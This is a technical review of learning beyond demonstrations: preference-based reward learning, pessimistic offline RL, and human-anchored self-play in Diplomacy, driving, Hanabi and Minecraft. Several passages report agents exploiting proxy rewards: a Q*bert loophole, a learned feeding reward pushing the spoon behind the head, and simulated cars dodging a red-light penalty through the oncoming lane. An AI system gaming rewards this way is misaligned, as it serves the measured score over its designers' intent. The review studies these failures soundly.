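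That method, T-REX, needs someone to supply the ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generated it automatically. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. More noise generally means worse performance, so the noise level supplies the ranking. For two recorded attempts A and B, a network with total learned rewards R(A) and R(B) predicts

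P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

Training adjusts the rewards to make this probability high whenever B contains less noise. Reinforcement learning then optimizes a policy for the learned reward, without access to the real score.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, which were two simulated robots and seven Atari video games. These are some of the real scores:

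| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |

The scores are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Q*bert, the policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This counts as an improvement by the game's score, but it is probably not the behaviour that anyone training a good Q*bert player would want.

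Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that is enough to guarantee an improvement over the demonstrator's average:

J* − J_D > d + 2·e / (1 − γ)

J* is the best possible return and J_D is the demonstrator's return. The term d measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from optimal, e is the largest error in the learned reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the condition multiplies e by 200. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, and the allowed error shrinks to zero as the demonstrator approaches the optimum. The largest error is taken over all possible situations, including those that no demonstration reached and where no ranking constrains the reward.

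The learned reward is therefore a proxy, and optimising it pushes the policy towards the situations in which it is least reliable. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the result on three simulated robot tasks, using the same kind of noise to produce examples of varying quality. The learned rewards picked the better of two unseen examples 93–98% of the time. Policies trained on them still did badly:

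| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance between them. These are equivalent while the spoon is in front of the face, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so better optimisation would not have helped.

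Extending a trend beyond the examples is also how D-REX made its simulated robots run faster. Keeping the policies close to the demonstrations would have kept the spoon in front of the face, but it would also have limited the robots' speed. High accuracy on similar examples doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) proposes a partial remedy by sampling many rewards that fit the ranking and calculating a cautious lower bound on a policy's performance. A low bound may reveal an exploit, but the bounds hold only if the rankings are accurate and the network has learned suitable features of the task.

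### What recent methods add to imitation

Recent methods that exceed their experts also use more than the demonstrations. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds the task's real reward, and its system relies less on the expert as its own results improve. The system earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without an expert. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and acknowledges that its success depends partly on tasks where seeking novelty happens to match the true reward.

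Even with a true reward, the behaviour an imitator first learned can limit what it learns next. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a strong chess network that had learned to imitate the results of a tree search and could play without searching. They trained it further through self-play, with wins, draws and losses as the reward. To keep the policy close to the original network, they preferred a reversed KL penalty, which penalises dropping moves that network gave high probability but barely penalises adopting rare ones. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and a version with the usual KL penalty gained about 16.

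The researchers then examined 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original network had chosen a wrong move. The two anchored versions corrected about 41% of the errors where the original had given the right move a probability above 30%. They corrected about 4% where that probability was between 5% and 15%, and none of 390 where it was below 5%. Miłosz and colleagues call this pattern "near-miss promotion" and say it occurs because training seldom samples low-probability moves.

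The reversed penalty barely discourages rare moves, so the anchor is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, and a longer run might have recovered more. But removing the anchor did not encourage exploration. The unanchored version put 99.9% of its probability on a single opening sequence of two moves by each side. AlphaGo Zero used added noise and search to avoid this kind of narrowing.

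## Learning from logged decisions: what pessimism gives up

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions. A chess program can test an unusual move by playing it, but trying an unfamiliar treatment may harm a patient, and nobody has a simulator of patients accurate enough to practise on. Jiang and Xie (2025) give this as the reason for learning offline in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

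Each entry in the log records a situation, the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next situation. An imitator would copy the actions. An offline learner also uses the rewards, so it can favour the decisions that turned out well. But it can't try actions that are missing from the log, so its estimates of their value are untested.

### How one wrong guess spreads

Offline methods usually estimate an action's value, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. Training repeatedly applies the same update to the entries in the log:

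Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the logged reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, including any that nobody tried there. A neural network also estimates a value for those untried actions, but the log has no entries that could directly correct those estimates.

Suppose a robot starts in situation A, where the log contains two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 2, and the other leads to B. The only logged action at B leads to C, and the only logged action at C ends the task with a reward of 1. C also has an untried action that earns nothing, but the network wrongly estimates its value at 5. With γ at 0.9, an update sets the value of the step from B to C to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.9. The next update sets the value of the step from A to B to 4.05 instead of 0.81.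 The robot then goes to B instead of taking the certain reward of 2, and ends up with nothing.

Thousands of log entries for A and B would not fix the error, because those entries are already correct and the error comes from C. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, about 60% of such an error would remain 50 steps earlier.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that a learner able to act corrects this kind of mistake by itself. It takes the untried action, receives no reward and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't test its estimate, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Training also makes the problem worse by favouring the actions with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates.

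### A cautious choice between two actions

A simple example of the usual remedy involves a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trials of one action, with an average reward of 0.60, and 4 trials of another, with an average of 0.70.

The second action has the higher average, but four trials are weak evidence. An action that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a 31% chance of averaging at least 0.75 over four trials. If the log contains ten such actions, the chance that at least one of them averages that much is about 98%. A learner that picks the highest average therefore often picks an action because chance has inflated its average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem "spurious correlation" in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

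A pessimistic learner compares lower bounds instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the average of n trials, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% intervals, δ is 0.05:

| | Trials | Average | Half-width of interval | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| Second action | 4 | 0.70 | 0.679 | 0.021 |

The pessimistic learner chooses the first action. If the second action kept its average of 0.70, its lower bound would overtake the first action's after 91 trials, but the learner can't add the missing 87 to a fixed log. More data about the first action alone would increase the number of trials the second needs, to 185 as the first action's lower bound approached 0.60.

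If the log were about 40 times as long, with the same proportions and averages, the second action would win. A KL penalty would stay the same because the proportions would not change.

### Caution over many steps

Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration extends this idea to sequences of decisions. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates every action's value from the log, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then picks the action with the highest reduced value and passes that value back to the previous step. When there are few enough situations and actions to count, the penalty can be proportional to 1/√n.

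Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the value of each of the robot's logged actions and reduces the untried action's value to zero. C is then worth 0.9, the step from B to C 0.71, and the step from A to B about 0.54. Ending the task at once is worth 1.9, so the robot does that and takes the reward of 2.

If the untried action had really been worth 5, the route through B would have been worth 4.05. The pessimistic robot would still have taken the 2, because the log would have been identical.

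Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, avoids estimating uncertainty explicitly, something that earlier methods had done poorly. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

α · [ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) − average Q(s, a) over logged actions ]

Minimising the first part lowers the value estimates, the highest ones most. The second part raises the estimates for logged actions. In situation C, where the estimates are 1 for the logged action and 5 for the untried one, about 98% of the downward push falls on the untried action. The logged rewards keep the logged action's estimate close to what people observed, but the log has no rewards for the untried action to keep its estimate from falling.

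If α is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value in each logged situation is no higher than its true value. The estimates for individual logged actions may still be too high.

This method is also an anchor. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the values are exact and not approximated by a network, it amounts to maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the log, π_log. In each situation the penalty is proportional to

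Σ_a π(a) · ( π(a)/π_log(a) − 1 )

For a policy that always takes an action with a logged probability of 0.001, this sum is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. Because the two have different coefficients, it is more useful to compare how fast they grow than to compare their values. Making the action ten times rarer in the logged data adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the sum by about ten.

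A deployed policy may also drift into situations that the log doesn't contain. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) trains several models to predict the next situation and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. The method lowers the values of unfamiliar situations and raises those of logged ones, so the policy tends to return to familiar situations. This could help a self-driving car recover from a mistake, but it also makes the car less likely to try a better route that nobody drove.

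### What the learner can guarantee

Write R(a) for an action's true mean and L(a) for its lower bound. The pessimistic learner picks the action â with the highest lower bound. If the bounds are valid, then for any other action b, R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(b), and therefore

R(b) − R(â) ≤ R(b) − L(b)

The learner does worse than an action b by at most the distance from b's true mean to b's lower bound, which is at most twice the half-width of b's interval. If b has 1,000 trials, the learner can do at most 0.086 worse. If b has 4 trials, the limit is 1.36, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

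Jiang and Xie give the corresponding result for sequences of decisions. If the learner's value estimates are flexible enough to represent the true values, its shortfall relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of log entries and C measures how well the log covers that policy's behaviour. C is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, between how often the policy produces the pair and how often the pair appears in the log. If the policy produces some pair 10% of the time and the log contains it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 100, and the same guarantee needs at least 100 times as much data as it would if C were 1. If the log never contains a pair that the policy produces, C is infinite.

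A pessimistic learner can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers, without knowing in advance which policies those are. Without pessimism, the comparable guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the learner could have chosen, so a single poorly covered policy can make the guarantee useless.

Guaranteeing that the best policy will be found requires more from the data. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe what is arguably the weakest sufficient condition, that the log covers every situation and action that one optimal policy would produce. The log fails this condition if the best policy depends on an action that nobody has tried.

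### Better than every recorded attempt

A log can cover a policy's situations and actions much more easily than it can record the whole policy in use. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, and the logged choices are random. Any particular sequence of 20 actions has about a one in a million chance of appearing in each attempt. But each action makes up half the data at each step, so if the situation doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2 for any policy.

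This allows a pessimistic learner to beat every attempt in its log. For example, suppose two recorded trips through a maze pass through the same junction. The first reaches the junction in 5 steps, then takes 40 more to reach the exit. The second takes 40 steps to reach the junction and 5 more to reach the exit. Each trip takes 45 steps, but following the first trip to the junction and the second from there to the exit takes only 10.

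The learner finds the short trip through the same update that spread the robot's error. The second trip reaches the exit soon after the junction, so the junction gets a high value, and updates pass that value back along the first trip. The short trip uses only actions that were already tried, so pessimism doesn't prevent the improvement.

Kumar and colleagues compared Conservative Q-Learning with behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the logged actions. These are some of their results, averaged over four training runs. For the walking robots, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For the mazes, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

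| Task | Source of the log | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Suboptimal trips | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| Medium maze | Suboptimal trips | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze | Suboptimal trips | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Random and expert policies | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert policy | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | Human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
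| Robot hand turning a pen | Demonstrations and an imitator's attempts | 56.9 | 39.2 |

The medium and large mazes are the best evidence for joining, because success there requires combining parts of different trips. The HalfCheetah result with mixed data is less informative, since the learner could score well just by identifying the expert's attempts. When the whole log came from an expert, using the rewards didn't improve the results, and in the last task it made them worse.

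Conservative Q-Learning's relative advantage over less cautious methods was also larger when data was scarce. With 1% of the recorded data for the Atari game Breakout, it scored 61, and the better of two standard methods scored 11. With 10% of the data, the scores were 269 and 151.

The result may be new as a whole, but each step in it comes from the data, as with the language models that combined different experts' facts. A pessimistic learner trained on a log of human Go games that never contained AlphaGo's Move 37 would have no basis for choosing it.

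### Other rules are just as good in the worst case

Jin and colleagues proved that pessimistic value iteration is minimax optimal for a class of linear problems, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. Minimax optimality means that no other method has a substantially smaller loss in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that this is a weak reason to prefer pessimism. They studied a single choice from a log of k actions and gave each action the score

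average reward + α/√n

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and picks the action with the highest average when α is zero. All three versions are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α stays within the usual confidence range. The worst case depends on the least-tried action, and we can't tell from the log whether that action is better or worse than its logged average. In the earlier example, pessimism picks the worse action if the second action's true mean is 0.70, and optimism does if it is 0.50.

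Xiao and colleagues also compared the rules on particular kinds of log and found that pessimism does well if at least one of the well-tried actions is good. If all of them are bad, pessimism picks a bad one, while optimism picks a better action that people had neglected.

They argue that the first situation is more common. Suppose a log contains plenty of data on m of the k actions, and every set of m actions is equally likely to be the well-tried one. Pessimism then has the better performance bound with probability at least 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of possible sets. With 3 well-tried actions out of 10, there are 120 sets, so the probability is above 99%. Real logs may favour pessimism even more, because people tend to repeat what works. But a good action in the log only limits the loss, and a much better one may still be missing.

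Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism is optimal if a method's loss is measured relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. When the best action barely appears in the log, its value is hard to estimate, so the criterion allows a large loss. Those are the cases in which a novel improvement is available, so this defence of pessimism works only if we give them less weight.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, cite this work as a sign that pessimism may have no special role, but their own method shows that a little pessimism can greatly lower the estimated value of rare actions. In their setting, a learner chooses an action in each round but observes only the reward of another policy's action. It estimates an action's value by dividing the observed reward by the probability p that the other policy takes that action, which compensates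 for seeing rare actions less often. Gabbianelli and colleagues add a small constant c to p. If c is 0.01, the estimate falls by 2% on average for an action with a p of 0.5, but by 91% for an action with a p of 0.001.

This adjustment makes the guarantee depend on how well the data cover the policy the learner is compared with. Without it, the guarantee depends on the rarest action, even if that action is irrelevant. If the logging policy chooses the best action with probability 0.5 and some other action with probability 0.001, the standard limit on the learner's loss is more than 20 times as large as the adjusted limit. Gabbianelli and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether pessimism is the best approach.

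### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also produce good behaviour when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They tested five offline methods, including Conservative Q-Learning, on dozens of datasets, and the resulting policies often performed well. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, many outperformed both behaviour cloning and the policy that had produced the log, and some outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

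Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner favours actions that keep it in logged situations for a long time. Recordings often stop at a failure, such as a fall, so avoiding the end of the data also means avoiding failure. In their simplest example, an agent in a grid must reach a key without touching lava, and the recording stops early if the agent touches lava. Agents trained on all three kinds of wrong reward reached the key. An agent trained to imitate the log failed, because a common action in the log can still lead to a place where recordings soon end.

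So when an offline learner beats an imitator on a benchmark, some of the gain may come from staying within a helpfully selected log rather than from pursuing the reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method with wrong rewards as well. Kumar and colleagues' comparison also includes the hopping robot, so their scores may partly reflect this effect.

The same bias can be harmful. If hospital records end when patients recover and go home, and a learner treats the end of a record as unknown, pessimism would favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants.

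They also find that collecting more varied data improves the best policy a learner can find with the true reward, but can make the learner more sensitive to errors in the reward. A narrow log leaves the learner few policies to choose from, which rules out improvements but may also protect against exploits.

### Replacing caution with new data

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises against deploying a policy learned from a log with poor coverage until more data is available. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, the learner collects that data itself. It starts from the policy and value estimates learned offline, then takes new actions and continues training on the results.

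If the learner stays pessimistic, it may never collect the data it needs. In the two-action example, it would keep choosing the first action, whose lower bound would rise towards 0.60, while the second action's lower bound stayed at 0.02. An optimistic learner compares upper bounds, so it would try the second action. If that action's average stayed at 0.70, its lower bound would pass the first action's current lower bound after 91 trials in total, 87 of them new. Those trials would reveal an improvement of 0.1 in reward on every later decision. If the average instead fell to 0.50, the second action's upper bound would drop below the first action's current upper bound, also after 91 trials, and the learner would have earned about 9 fewer units of reward over the 87 new trials than if it had always taken the first action.

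Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the bonus that online methods use to encourage exploration, with its sign reversed. Moving from logged data to live trials therefore calls for adding this term instead of subtracting it.

Abandoning pessimism suddenly can also cause problems, because the learner's old estimates may be too low. Suppose offline training gave a good action a value of 0.5 when it actually earns 2. If the learner then tries a poor action that earns 1, that action will look like an improvement. Performance may fall until new trials of the good action correct its estimate.

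A KL penalty towards demonstrations can also slow online learning when the reference policy's spread of actions is too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* narrowed this spread deliberately in the experiment described earlier, but also found that it can narrow without any intervention. When a neural network learned to imitate demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, the spread of its predicted actions collapsed in situations away from the demonstrations, and was smallest where the network had no data.

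If two Gaussian policies have the same spread σ and their average actions are a distance d apart, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). When d is 1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 0.5 to 5,000 nats. The penalty then pulls the policy strongly towards what is only a guess.

Setting a minimum spread would keep the penalty finite, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards poor guesses. The paper instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose spread grows with distance from the data. This weakened the penalty in unfamiliar situations, and the resulting policies did significantly better than earlier methods on walking and hand-control tasks. Pessimistic value iteration does the reverse and penalises unfamiliar actions most. Each approach makes sense in its setting, because only the online learner can find out whether an unfamiliar action works.

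Some settings allow a few new trials but not continuous experimentation. Yin and colleagues describe "low-adaptive exploration" as a compromise between offline and online learning. It limits how often the learner may change its policy while collecting data. A hospital, for example, could approve one new treatment policy, observe the results for several months, and then decide whether to approve another.

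New trials correct mistakes about what an action leads to, but they can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing, and they would reinforce behaviour that exploits it. Li and colleagues note that online learning needs a reward that is reliable everywhere, because exploration can take the learner anywhere, whereas an offline learner can sometimes learn from one that is reliable only within its data.

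## Diplomacy: when better play depends on human conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, a move's value depends on how other players interpret it and respond, so a record of human play is evidence about which moves will succeed. In the earlier cases, people's habits supplied examples but did not determine what counted as success. A winning Go move wins even if players traditionally avoid it, and a treatment's effect doesn't depend on how often doctors prescribe it.

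### Seven players and their conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Supply centres are in 34 of the provinces, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, players write an order for every unit they control, then reveal them all at once. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water or support another unit, including another player's. Success usually requires support from other players, and a support order only works if it matches the move the other unit makes.

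Most AI research uses the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through moves. Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of the squares, so three survivors with 12, 12 and 10 centres score 37%, 37% and 26%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

In a game between two opposed players, such as Go, ideal self-play approaches a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is balanced. This guarantee does not hold in Diplomacy. Two allies may be able to attack from the north or the south, and either plan works if both follow it. Self-play will settle on one plan, but nothing steers it towards the one that people use. Having more than two players is not enough to cause this problem, since self-play has produced superhuman programs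 for six-player poker, where players gain little by cooperating.

### Strong among copies, weak among strangers

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. They first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the same map and rules. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after adjusting for luck.

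A version of DORA was trained for the full seven-player game. In each test game, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, combined search with networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
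| Second training run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but this can't be because DORA is weak in general, since SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed played badly with each other. The human-initialised agent learned by a similar method, but it started from networks trained on human games and used the human-trained network to suggest moves during training. It did very well among SearchBots but very badly among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the starting point of training influences which conventions an agent learns.

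Suppose two allies each choose a northern or southern attack. Each gains 1 if both choose north, 1.2 if both choose south, and nothing if they differ. People choose north 90% of the time.

Self-play may settle on south, which earns each copy 1.2, more than any pair of human players could earn by attacking from the north. But with a human partner, always choosing south earns 0.12 on average, while always choosing north earns 0.90. South is the better choice only if partners choose it more than about 45% of the time.

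### Search with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that uses human games to choose among conventions. It first trains an imitation policy τ on those games. During search, each player i then tries to maximise

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_others) − λ·KL(π_i‖τ_i)

Here u_i is player i's expected reward, which depends on all players' policies. The second term is the KL penalty, with λ in place of β. The search applies this penalty to every player, including the six that the agent does not control.

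On each turn, the agent draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, where an action is a complete set of orders. It then repeatedly samples an action for every player and estimates the value of the resulting position with a network trained on human games. For each action a, it keeps a running average Q(a) of how well that action would have done against the others' choices. As the search continues, each player's policy approaches

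π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ )

This has the same form as π* in the first section, but Q now changes as the other players' policies change.

As λ goes to infinity, every player imitates people. As λ goes to zero, the search looks only for good replies to the other players' policies and ignores how people usually choose between the candidate actions. The example with two attacks has these outcomes:

| Setting | Chance of choosing north | Gain with a copy | Gain with a person |
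|---|---|---|---|
| λ → ∞ (pure imitation) | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.25 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| λ → 0, settling on north | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| λ → 0, settling on south | 0% | 1.20 | 0.12 |

When λ is above about 0.22, the only stable outcome is for both players to favour north. Below that, south is stable too, and the result depends on where the search starts. At λ = 0.25, the anchor leads the agent to the human convention and the reward removes the 10% of cases in which people depart from it, so the agent does better with a person than an imitator would. But the same anchor would keep the agent attacking from the north even if people were willing to switch, so it can preserve a poor convention.

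Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent predicted the orders in 226 human games, and how well it scored against six imitators. With the regularisation weight λ at 10⁻³, piKL beat unregularised search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. With λ at 10⁻¹, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and achieved 1.4 times the imitator's score. DORA's preferred order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

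piKL scored modestly higher than unregularised search. In games that mixed eight different agents, piKL averaged 32.9% and the best unregularised search averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. But the unregularised agent also took its candidate actions and value estimates from networks trained on human games, so the comparison measures the effect of the penalty and understates how much human data contributed overall.

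In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that tree search guided by an imitator predicted people's moves slightly better than the imitator alone. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Strong players plan ahead, so a model of them needs to plan too. The versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitators. But for two-player games with opposed interests, the paper's theory gives no reason to expect the penalty itself to add strength. It guarantees only that piKL approaches an equilibrium of the original game to within an error bound proportional to the penalty's weight, λ.

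### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a version of piKL in self-play training as well as during games. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players vary in how closely they follow human habits, so it predicts the other players using a range of λ values, in most turns from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. It chooses its own action with λ at 10⁻⁴, except on the first turn, when it uses 10⁻² to produce more varied and human-like openings.

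The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. Four agents played 50 games each. The rankings below use Elo ratings and cover the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human data in training | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalties of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ | 1 | 27% |
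| Diplodocus-Low | Penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitators, with no penalty on its own play | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | None | 32 | 13% |

A human player came second with 25%. The standard errors were 4 points for both versions of Diplodocus and 6 for that player, so Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot either. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

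### Anchoring the prediction and freeing the move

Diplodocus was barely penalised for departing from human play. With λ at 10⁻⁴, a candidate action that has 1/3,000 of the usual action's probability under the imitation model becomes equally likely if it raises the expected score by just 0.08 percentage points. BRBot had no penalty on its own play and still averaged 10 points more than DORA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from predicting other players well. An agent that does this can choose a move no person would make, as long as the move works against people's likely replies.

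In games among a fixed group of AI agents, BRBot averaged 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28–29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this gap partly to Diplodocus's more realistic model of people, who make fewer serious mistakes than an imitator does. BRBot had learned to exploit errors that real opponents seldom make.

Starting from human data was not enough. Another agent started from human-trained networks but continued with unpenalised self-play, and averaged only 15% in the same group. Its predictions of human moves became less accurate as training went on. A similar drift from human play would not have hurt AlphaGo Master, because a player can win at Go without the opponent's cooperation.

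In Diplomacy, the anchor helps because it supplies information about how the other players are likely to behave, which the rules leave out. A moderate anchor can therefore raise performance as well as limit harm. The score is exact, so the anchor does not have to guard against a faulty reward.

### Driving and Hanabi

Road users also depend on one another's expectations. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some versions also had a KL penalty for diverging from an imitator trained on just 30 minutes of human driving. The researchers tested each policy among cars that replayed recorded human journeys.

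The penalty cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. The anchored drivers kept greater distances, gave way more often, and averaged 64 time steps per journey instead of 38. But they left the road in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%, so their overall success rate was almost unchanged at about 97%. The recorded cars could not react, so the test covers only part of coordination with people. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, because rewards for reaching goals safely do not guarantee realistic behaviour.

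Designers can instead write conventions into the reward. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, an earlier self-play system called Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found an exploit in a similar approach. Their reward penalised cars for crossing the stop line on a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane. An anchor to human driving would probably have discouraged this, but it isn't essential, since Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations on the same tests.

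Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. The maximum score is 25. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, started several agents from the same imitator and gave the KL penalty a weight λ between 0 and 0.7, with the remaining weight on the reward. These are results from 5,000 games that each agent played with a copy of itself, and from a separate test on human moves:

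| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The average score peaked at 23.42 with λ = 0.13, compared with 19.53 for the imitator. The unanchored agent also outscored the imitator when playing with a copy of itself, but coordinated badly when paired with the imitator. Copies can score highly without human conventions, since another method has averaged 24.61. The conventions may have helped here because, without the penalty, the agent abandoned the imitator's strategies before it found equally good ones.

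Dizdarević and colleagues also report results that count against anchoring. They paired agents with simulated human partners and gave methods that learn from human games a small dataset. In the two-player game, the anchored agent scored an average of 12.76. Off-belief learning, a method designed for coordination with unfamiliar partners, averaged 21.04 without any human data. An anchor built from little data may therefore be less useful than a policy that relies less on any particular convention. A written description can also supply conventions. Adding one to the prompt of the language model DeepSeek-R1 raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, although this test covered only 100 games.

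### Assistants and the people they help

Language is the clearest example of a convention that an assistant has to share. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out, an agent that learned to communicate entirely through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. But an assistant can follow its users' conventions without being limited to what human assistants do.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Minecraft. The assistant helped a person build a house without seeing the plan, so it had to infer the goal from the person's actions. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and used piKL to turn an imitator into a model of the user. This model built most of a house in 20 minutes, as people did. The plain imitator was slower. Models trained only on reward were much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly.

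They then trained the assistant with the simulated user. The human anchor applied to the simulated user, and the assistant was not penalised for departing from what a human assistant would do. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When a user removed one misplaced block, the new assistant often removed similar ones.

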